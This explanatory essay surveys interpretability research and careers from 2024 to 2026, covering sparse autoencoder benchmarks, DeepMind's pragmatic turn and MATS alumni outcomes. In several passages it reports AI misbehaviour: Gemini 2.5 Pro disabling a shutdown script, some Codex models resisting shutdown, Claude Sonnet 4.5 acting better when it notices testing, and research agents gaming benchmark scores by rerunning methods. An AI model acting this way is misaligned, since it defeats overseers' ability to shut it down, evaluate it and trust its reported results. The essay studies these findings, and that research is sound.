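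When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell them apart, and four of the seven were the old reconstruction measures that SAEBench was meant to improve on. This weakens the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, since one of their clear leads was on the test of misleading associations. It does not overturn the case, because they also led on tests that he found more reliable.

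Quick refutation had exposed weak defences in robustness research, but in interpretability it exposed a weak benchmark, SAEBench, 14 months after its release. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't check results the way a person can see that an altered picture still shows a cat. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained ones on several common tests. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether explanations of a network have an objective ground truth.

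### A benchmark for circuits

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare methods on two problems, finding circuits and finding where a model stores a particular concept. The four tasks are the indirect-object sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They chose the last two because few people had studied them, which makes it harder for a method to do well by fitting the field's most familiar examples.

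To test a circuit, researchers keep its components' activations and replace all others in the model with activations from a changed prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original behaviour that remains. It is calculated much as in activation patching, with 0% for the model with every component's activations replaced and 100% for the full model.

They measure this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and take the area under the resulting curve. Suppose method A keeps 80% of the behaviour with a tenth of the connections, method B keeps 40%, and both start at zero and reach 100% with the whole model. If straight lines join the points, A scores 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85 and B scores 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65. A method therefore can't score well just by including most of the network in its circuit. A second score measures how far the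 curve is from 100% in either direction, because a circuit that leaves out the heads working against the right answer can do better than the full model.

On the task of locating concepts, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method that learns from labelled examples did best. Mueller and colleagues took the clear differences between methods as a sign of real progress in the field. However, both competitions compare only methods that look inside the model. They meet only part of Casper's demand because they don't show whether an engineer would do better by retraining the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team came closer to meeting it by testing its methods against simpler ones on a set of tasks.

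### Did newcomers take them up?

Newcomers helped build these benchmarks. Karvonen and Rager, who led SAEBench, listed their affiliation as independent, and the project took place within MATS with a grant from Open Philanthropy. ICML published SAEBench, so building benchmarks could earn the kind of credit that robustness researchers had long received. Its code is public, and its designers wanted the tests to take one or two hours per autoencoder, which suits someone without a laboratory.

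Mueller and colleagues opened two public leaderboards, with a hidden test set to discourage people from tuning their methods to it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest that the older field's main workshop held using their benchmark. In the contest, combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, as did discarding components whose effect was unstable.

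There is no good count of how many entrants were new to the field. Chanin's "de facto standard" refers to people who design autoencoders, a narrower group than the beginners who explore a model in a weekend. The benchmark for circuits may be harder for beginners to use. GPT-2 small, the model on which many of them learned, completes 92% of the indirect-object sentences correctly but answers only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions, which leaves hardly any behaviour to explain on the multiple-choice task.

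A newcomer who enters through a leaderboard may also hear less about safety. SAEBench's one-paragraph impact statement says that better interpretability is more likely to reduce harm but could also speed up AI development. A MATS scholar working on the same code would have had to write a research plan with a theory of impact.

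## Doubts about sparse autoencoders and the turn to practical tasks, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders that newcomers could use. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. In March 2025 people from the same team reported that these features had performed worse than a much simpler tool on a safety task. Groups at Stanford and MIT had published similar results in the previous two months. By the end of 2025 the team had given up on reverse-engineering whole models and was urging other researchers to do the same.

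### Detecting harmful requests

Because nobody knows a language model's true features, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task in a March 2025 post. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, the features should already help with some task that people care about for other reasons. They chose the task of detecting users who ask a chatbot for something harmful.

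A linear probe for this job uses every number in the activation, while a sparse probe uses only a few of the autoencoder's features. The team expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector with few inputs is less likely to pick up an accidental cue. In their data, some harmless prompts were questions but all the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could have learned that a question mark means "safe".

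After cleaning the data, the team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. Some test prompts hid a harmful request inside a jailbreak that was not in the training data. Others contained alarming text but only asked the model to repeat it in capitals or list synonyms for its key words, and the team counted these as harmless.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, and they also handled new prompts of the familiar kind. But they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, although the team had predicted the opposite. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given only the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse, so the autoencoder had discarded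 information useful for the task.

The comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoders, because the team had used them to find the question-mark cue, and removing that cue also helped the linear probe. The team could not say why the autoencoder features did worse. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, or it might have one that the autoencoder failed to learn.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the result was weaker evidence about autoencoders than it seemed, because even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that work better on new prompts. Another reader pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. An autoencoder that had found the model's concept would then do worse on the benchmark, even though it was a better guide to what the model will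 do. This reader suggested predicting whether the model would refuse a request, which would be a fairer test of understanding, although a company that wants to filter harmful requests would care more about the original test.

### A contest over 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors, so the study wasn't independent of the DeepMind work.

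The group simulated an engineer who tries several methods on validation data and uses the best one on new data. The engineer first had five ordinary methods, and the group then added sparse probes to see whether the final results improved. The sparse probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it made the average result on new data slightly worse.

An extra option can do harm because a method may win the selection by luck. Suppose that a sparse probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and an ordinary probe 0.90, but on new data they score 0.88 and 0.89. The engineer picks the sparse probe and loses 0.01. (These numbers are invented. The score is the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

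Kantamneni and colleagues expected the features to help most when data were poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and randomly mislabeled up to half of the examples. On average, the sparse probes did no better than ordinary ones under any of these conditions. They often did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, for instance because it was in another language.

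In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study, the group wrote that they would repeatedly get a promising result for sparse autoencoders, look hard for a strong simple method to compare against, and find that the advantage disappeared. They added that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes it less likely that they designed the comparison to make SAEs look bad.

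### Steering a model towards a topic

Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration had suggested that sparse autoencoders could also be used to change a model's behaviour by turning a feature up. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. It used two open Gemma models, the Gemma Scope autoencoders and 500 concepts for each of four settings.

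A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which falls further than an ordinary average when one rating is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a model that talks only about the bridge scores badly.

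The group also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. Difference in means, one of the competing methods, takes very little work because the researcher only averages the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction for the concept is (2, 0), and adding a multiple of it to the activations steers the model.

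| Method | Detection (AUC, 0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not applicable | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the group's own new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The same, with labelled examples used to choose the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
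| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model worked best by a wide margin. The autoencoders' poor detection result was largely due to labelling, since the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the group chose features by testing them on labelled examples instead of relying on their automatic descriptions. Steering did not improve in the same way. Linear probes, which had clearly beaten autoencoders on harmful requests, were worse at steering.

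Wu and colleagues acknowledged that weak labels explained part of the result. Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They labelled features with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, their features steered nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

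They rightly call this a partial rebuttal. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and only tags that appeared at least 50 times. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on the original ones, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so the LoRA score they matched came from a harder test. They showed that some features steer well for common topics, but someone who needs to steer a model away from a rare and subtle behaviour can't count on finding such a feature.

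### Finding what nobody knew to look for

Nanda said in the discussion of the March post that the result on harmful requests had not by itself changed his mind. He said autoencoders had also failed at other jobs, such as making a model forget a subject. They had known faults, including missing features and absorption, in which a feature for "pig" takes over part of a feature for "mammal". The few successes seemed contrived or were discoveries rather than improvements on a task. He thought good uses should have been easier to find if the method was as good as people had hoped. Smith and colleagues said they would put aside fundamental research on autoencoders for the time being, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

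A later result supports these doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at ICML 2026, reports tests on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variance in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features.

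The main reply is that these comparisons leave out what autoencoders do best. Unlike linear probes, autoencoders don't need labelled examples, so researchers can use them without already knowing what to look for. This matters because safety researchers worry most about faults that nobody thought to test for. The question-mark cue is a small example. Nanda's team also credited autoencoders with showing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping researchers extract a hidden goal. The team kept the method as a tool for exploration.

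Simpler methods are competitive here too. Kantamneni and colleagues found misleading cues in their data by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and reading the passages that scored highest. In the auditing game, researchers tried to find a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model, and searching the training data by meaning worked well.

Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering the unexpected. He saw more promise in cases where no available data can separate good reasoning from bad. In one experiment, he and his colleagues used a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, relying partly on gender. They examined the features it used and switched off those about gender, without any new labelled examples. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks said this made him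 less confident that the technique would work on harder problems but did not undermine his argument. A commenter doubted that such cases would be common, since a determined developer could usually create the missing data.

Marks also objected to treating linear probes as a competing kind of interpretability. He argued that if a researcher uses a probe only as a classifier and learns nothing from its direction, it is ordinary machine learning, and people should think less of interpretability in general when the probe outperforms its methods. This conclusion is harder on the field than the team's own, which mostly concerned one method.

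### The case against the whole field

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott made a broader case against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following molecules. They doubted that anyone could compress the behaviour of a large model, whose weights fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. If someone could, they thought, the model need not have been so large.

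They put a paragraph at under a kilobyte, which would make the compression about a billion to one. But few safety uses need a single paragraph about the whole model. A developer who wants to know why a model threatened an executive needs an explanation of that behaviour. Their point about rare cases is stronger, because a short account keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, where systems often do harm. Nanda's team later described a similar split between a clear structure that drives most behaviour and a long tail of messy rules that researchers have barely explained.

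Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed. Researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT responded to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. DeepMind spent months explaining how a model with 70 billion weights did one task, and the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" and wanted it to receive fewer resources.

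The newsletter version of the essay opens with the claim that Google DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability. The wording on the website of AI Frontiers, the essay's publisher, is more accurate and limits the change to sparse autoencoders. A student who read the newsletter could easily have concluded that the team had closed.

Their alternative was representation engineering, which works with patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks had helped to develop. AxBench, the benchmark that had badly damaged the case for sparse autoencoders, also tested one technique from this approach, linear artificial tomography. It steered models slightly worse than the autoencoders did and detected concepts about as poorly. Representation engineering includes other techniques, so these results don't refute it, but they give it little support.

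In the essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott also offered an explanation for the field's popularity. They called it "an attractor for researchers with neat aesthetic tastes", people with a mathematical bent who want a complete account of how a thing works. Olah and Nanda had described their own motives in much the same way, though more fondly. Commenting on the DeepMind team's later change of course, Hendrycks also blamed what he called genius worship of Olah. Taste and admiration can explain why people joined the field, but they aren't evidence of whether the research works.

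### A pragmatic vision

Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. That December, his team at Google DeepMind published A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability, which David Bau answered at the NeurIPS workshop. The team was disappointed with progress on ambitious work, including its own. It also thought most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments.

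The team asked researchers to choose a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and then a proxy task that could be measured on today's models and would track progress towards that goal. As a warning, the team cited its own year of work on autoencoders, when it had improved how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations for a given number of active features without knowing what anyone could do with a better score. It learned more from a few months of trying to use the features.

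Their leading example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at noticing when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations for this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple steering. The DeepMind team thought it unlikely that the direction itself contained something that made the model misbehave.

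They also warned that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark full of such models but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

The team argued that researchers should begin with the simplest method that might work, even if it doesn't involve examining the model's internals. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and learned that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown, so the explanation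 may not hold for every model.

The team said its proposal was broader than mechanistic interpretability and didn't much care what people called it. It claimed that the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers "transfer well to important and neglected problems" elsewhere in safety. If so, someone who spent two years on circuits before changing subject lost less than the critics of 2023 feared, and the value of an entrant's whole career (v in the earlier arithmetic) is higher. The evidence is the team's own experience, and its members work at a leading company and are among the most accomplished in the field. They haven't compared themselves with researchers who started in evaluations or control, and a student with one project on GPT-2 small may have much less to transfer.

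### Open-ended science and the two scoreboards

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability in 2023 by comparing it to Galileo's astronomy, objected to how the team chose problems. He thought that asking what work will have the most impact within ten years steers people away from important science, because nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory. He saw the post as one more sign that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small reductions in risk and stopped trying to understand intelligence. He later added that the team's approach was more principled than most of what he had in mind.

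One commenter replied that most progress comes from small steps, so anyone who thinks small steps can succeed should favour them. Another noted that curiosity had also driven the research that made AI dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that the field sped up only when it set this aside to pursue scores that were easier to read.

The team had anticipated part of his objection. It agreed that some of the field should follow curiosity and might find things focused work would miss. But it expected that too many people already did, because researchers enjoy that work most. The disagreement is therefore partly about proportions, which nobody has measured. The team admitted it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded.

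The 2026 forum post that objected to judging interpretability on the same scale as simpler methods is also relevant to this compromise. Its author feared that a field with separate measures for understanding a model and for changing a result would end up using only the second. One of the post's examples is a method that uses a language model to describe another model's activations in words. The description may include thoughts that are not there, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. The author feared that such work would fail as an explanation and eventually as a safety measure.

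The DeepMind team's best answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. A researcher can predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, or look for a goal that a colleague has hidden in a model, and either attempt can fail. This works for explanations of particular behaviours but helps less with basic research, which may take years to produce its first prediction. The team's advice to check for results after about two weeks would end many such projects.

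### What newcomers heard and chose

Interest in the field did not visibly fall after the negative results and the change at Google DeepMind, and submissions to its workshop kept rising. But nobody seems to have sorted the submissions by topic, so they don't show whether newcomers had moved away from autoencoders or how many had heard the doubts.

The doubts also gave people a good kind of small project, which was to test an autoencoder against a simple method. The models and autoencoders are free, and a negative result can be published. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment for most forums within a day on a single machine with data-centre GPUs, and for some forums on a gaming card. Students had long been able to find this kind of work in robustness research.

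Programme applications are harder to interpret because MATS has dropped its separate interpretability track and, as far as is publicly known, has not published its applicants' preferences by subject since the negative results. Applicants may have lost interest in interpretability, or they may be applying to work with the same mentors under another heading.

In 2022 Nanda advised beginners to start with GPT-2 small and toy models. In December 2025 his team did not consider either broadly useful, and said that projects on them needed an unusually convincing link to safety. It recommended newer, less explored subjects, such as models that reason at length before answering, where it thought a researcher could have far more impact than on autoencoders. It advised people early in their careers to usually start with a tentative proxy task and change it as they learn, because research that follows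 curiosity alone takes more judgement. Nanda's guide for beginners, published three months earlier, still counted autoencoders among the essential techniques, so a newcomer who read both in 2026 would have received somewhat mixed advice.

If newcomers follow this advice, each of them probably does more work relevant to catastrophic risk. But interpretability may also attract fewer people who would not otherwise have come to AI safety, since reading a chatbot's transcripts to see why it ignored an instruction is less obviously appealing to a mathematician than finding rotations inside a network that does addition. The DeepMind team told readers who wanted both scientific beauty and a good outcome from AI that the two were fairly compatible. It gave the puzzle of why a particular Claude model was deceptive as an example of fun and useful work, but conceded that its members might choose other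 projects if they cared only about their curiosity.

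## Where researchers who entered through interpretability went

By the time Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in 2025, several cohorts of newcomers had already trained in the subject and moved on to jobs, grants or something else. The best records of what happened to them come from MATS, which has surveyed its alumni several times. MATS doesn't report results for interpretability scholars separately, although they did 44% of the research in its winter 2023–24 cohort. They may have done better or worse than MATS alumni overall.

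### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. Many of those who planned to continue with research were interested in mechanistic interpretability.

The survey's response rate was 46%, and about 85 alumni did not reply. The share of all alumni still in alignment could have been anywhere from 36%, if all the non-respondents had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed. It was probably below the survey's 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a form about it.

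Only one of the 72 survey respondents (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. MATS had first published a figure of 7%, then removed two people from a later cohort and two who had replied late. Counting the late replies gives 3 of 74, or 4.1%. A MATS organiser later said that the programme's longer-running career records showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities, a much larger capabilities share than the survey found. An outside researcher reviewed more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 4.5% worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, but he sorted the profiles quickly by eye. If one scholar in safety outweighs at least five typical capability researchers, as MATS's organisers estimate, the programme does much more good than harm even at eight to one.

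The winter 2023–24 MATS cohort had the most interpretability research and has the most detailed follow-up. After the programme, 36 scholars continued their projects for four more months. MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after that extension ended.

| Situation in December 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| Doctoral study | 4 |
| Job at an established organisation | 3 |
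| Co-founded Decode Research | 1 |
| Industry job outside safety, to build skills | 1 |
| No paid work | 3 |

(The counts are worked out from percentages. MATS also gives 6%, or one person, for technical safety organisations, so the three established organisations may not all be of that kind.)

Most of these scholars had hoped to join a frontier AI company. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned this and managed it, although one person took a technical job outside safety at such a company. The people Anthropic hired from courses and independent projects were not typical. These figures cover only 18 people over five months, a short time to find a research job, so they mainly show that the months after a mentoring programme can be precarious.

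A third survey, from 2025, received 123 replies. MATS treats it as an upper bound on the programme's effect, because alumni who are doing well and keep in touch are the most likely to answer. Between half and four-fifths of respondents, or more in some cohorts, said they worked at an AI safety organisation. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, and 21 a reference from their mentor. Much of the benefit was therefore in convincing employers, which may help one applicant get a job over another without increasing the number of people working in safety.

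In its advertising, MATS says that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security. That is close to the 2024 survey's figure, but including security makes the category broader, and recruitment notices are unlikely to include caveats.

None of these figures shows what alumni would have done without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that a publication of theirs would possibly or probably not have happened otherwise, but that is a much smaller effect than changing someone's career. One respondent said they would probably not have gone into technical research at all without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that this change had been for the better. In the earlier arithmetic, this person might count as a gain if they would otherwise have left safety, or as a loss if they would have done more useful work on policy.

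### Staying in interpretability or moving to other safety work

Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing were co-authors on the 2023 copy-suppression paper. McDougall went on to interpretability work at Anthropic. Conmy also stayed in interpretability and joined Google DeepMind, which The Cognitive Revolution lists as his affiliation. Rushing, a computer science undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, moved to AI control, which looks for safeguards that work even if a model is misaligned. An archived MATS testimonials page describes him as working on it with Buck Shlegeris and Redwood Research.

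Daniel Tan (2024) gave a fuller account of leaving in the essay *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. He had built a tool at a hackathon for displaying circuits of sparse autoencoder features, then taken part in the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream. Later he looked for the circuits that make a small Gemma model refuse harmful requests and found little of interest. After about six months he concluded that the insides of models were too messy for the field's existing theories. He thought it "pretty damning" that the indirect-object circuit from 2022 was still the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model.

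Tan wanted to know what goals and beliefs a model has, and improving the methods for taking it apart didn't excite him. He moved to the MATS stream of Owain Evans, whose group studies models mostly through their behaviour. The group found, for example, that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to work out that B is A. A commenter objected that calling such work interpretability was confusing, since it hardly concerns a model's internals. Tan agreed that "model internals" was the wrong description but kept the word "interpretability" because the work had a similar aim.

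He posted the essay in December 2024, three months before Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders, and noted that he was leaving just as other people were becoming more optimistic, which makes it less likely that he was following a trend. He also doubted how well his skills would carry over. Interpretability had taught him to distrust his own results and to produce an informative graph quickly, but little about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing fast code for large experiments. He warned that this was a sample of one. His experience still counts against the DeepMind team's claim that interpretability skills transfer well, because he was much closer to the typical newcomer than the team's members were.

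People can also change subject without changing jobs, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did when it turned to practical tasks. A survey based on job titles would count the whole team as having stayed in interpretability.

Some alumni stayed for the original reasons. One respondent to the 2024 survey was trying to break neural networks down into their parts, hoping this would let interpretability get started properly. Strong interpretability would then make it possible to study the foundations of agency, which in turn would make alignment research possible.

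People who left AI safety altogether appear in these records only as anonymous replies. One was a postdoc working on an unrelated subject who still thought about alignment in their spare time. Another said that MATS had made them feel they had no place in the safety community and had slowed their involvement, but wondered whether this was useful to learn. Named accounts come mostly from people who still write for the alignment forums. Tan and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie both explained publicly why they had turned away from interpretability, and both remained in AI safety. A collection of only such essays would suggest that nearly everyone stays in the field.

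### Organisations that entrants founded

About 10% of MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 co-founded a start-up in AI safety or security, by the programme's own count. Several of these start-ups work on interpretability or began with it.

Apollo Research is the best-known example. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote the 2023 post on whether to publish interpretability research. Apollo has had an interpretability team, but it is known mainly for testing whether models deceive their developers. MATS quotes Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. One respondent to the 2024 survey said much the same, though that may also have been Hobbhahn. He has since mentored for MATS, which may bias him in its favour, but he is well placed to know how he met his colleagues.

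Timaeus, which Jesse Hoogland leads, uses singular learning theory to study how structure develops inside networks during training. The theory is a branch of statistics suited to models whose parameters can take many different values without changing the output. Another survey respondent had organised two conferences on the theory and alignment, and thought they probably wouldn't have happened in any form without MATS. That is a good sign of recruitment, because the subject gave mathematicians a reason to meet people from alignment.

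Decode Research's free tools also make it easier for newcomers to enter the field. Other alumni went into companies that sell interpretability. Leap Labs, which received the grant for model-agnostic methods, is on MATS's list of start-ups. Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo and a MATS mentor, later moved to Goodfire. Whether people who join these companies still work on catastrophic risk depends on what the customers pay for, which can't be determined from a list of employers.

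Averages over individuals are misleading when some of them found organisations. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 entrants stayed in safety and would not otherwise have come. If one of the 100 founded an organisation that employed 20 more such people, that number would double. But those employees would also have to be new to safety, and an organisation that hires from the same small pool as others in the field mostly moves people between employers.

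Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that a shortage of new organisations was one of the main limits on the field's growth, and that the field gave researchers more status and pay than founders. He also thought that the cautious, theoretical habits of mind that make people worry about catastrophe do not help them start companies. He declared a conflict of interest, since he runs an organisation he helped to build. If he is right about temperament, interpretability, which attracts people who like careful puzzles, will not reliably produce founders, and the ones it did produce were partly due to luck.

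### People whom the programmes turned away

The surveys cover only people whom MATS accepted. In winter 2023–24, 429 people applied for 63 places, enough for about 15% of them. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, a rate of about 5%. Kidd estimated that applications from prospective fellows were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and the number of researchers working in the field by a factor of 1.25. If both rates held, the number of applicants per working researcher would double in just under two years.

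Many rejected applicants could probably have done the work. Kidd wrote that they include very proficient researchers and engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who can't find a better option. Selection is also noisy. Across three cohorts, the information in MATS applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A timed coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them.

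The test may still be useful. If MATS admits mostly people with high scores, their scores differ little, so the test may look uninformative within the group even though it would have separated good candidates from bad ones in the full pool. But near the cut-off, chance must often decide who gets an offer.

Rejection may also affect where people go next. Selection for empirical interpretability streams emphasized mathematics and research skill, while selection for control and oversight streams put more weight on software engineering and communication. This comparison excludes Nanda's stream, which runs its own selection. A mathematician rejected from interpretability is therefore not necessarily a strong candidate for the subjects that critics wanted newcomers to choose, and may need another year of preparation first.

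Returning applicants were more successful than first-time ones, mostly because they got through the early stages more often. They may have improved in the meantime, or the weaker applicants may have given up. Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who gave up, so the discouragement that Segerie worried about in 2023 hasn't been measured. How much it harms the field depends on who gave up. The field is no smaller if someone who would never have considered safety without interpretability returns to an ordinary job, but it does lose out if someone who would have done well in evaluations spends a year trying for an interpretability place and then leaves. The earlier formula misses both cases because it counts only people who got in.

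### AI agents and the demand for junior researchers

By 2026 newcomers also had to compete with AI agents, which could do much of a junior researcher's work of reading the literature, proposing a method, running the experiment and checking the result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know whether AI systems, which were already helping to build their successors, could also speed up alignment research. The test problem was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better on it than human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

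In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model that had the fault. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could see one another's results.

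The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If the untrained model scores 0.6 out of 1 on a benchmark and the trained one scores 0.9, the method has closed 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% of the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that fails to improve any one benchmark gets zero. A method that clearly damages the model's general ability is disqualified.

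For the human comparison, the group paid 28 people to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for the same benchmarks. All had written a paper on one of the faults and had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, with an average of 2.5 years. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

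The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could correct their mistakes and try again. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both preserved the model's general ability and scored above zero, and a researcher who had seen that result would probably have made changes. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. The most able researchers at the leading companies might also have done better than these 28.

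In a second experiment, the group started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let 30 others choose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well. This is more worrying for newcomers, because suggesting a direction was one of the things an experienced person might still have been expected to add. (The agents had already read the published literature, which is itself human work.)

An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960 before the price of the GPUs, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. Someone still has to watch the agents, because the group found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, most often an agent rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

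Chen and colleagues measured performance on tasks, not demand for staff, and there seem to be no good figures on how hiring of junior safety researchers changed in 2026. Training programmes were still growing, and MATS moved to three cohorts a year and added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. Chen and colleagues' study came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so at least some newcomers were being paid to build the agents.

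The effect on interpretability may be slower, because the agents relied on benchmarks to measure their progress and a hidden one to check whether the gains were real. Interpretability researchers have no such check on whether an explanation of a network is correct, and Chen and colleagues exclude hard-to-supervise research of this kind from their claims. They suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine the promising ones. Picking a good benchmark takes judgement that newcomers used to acquire by running the experiments themselves.
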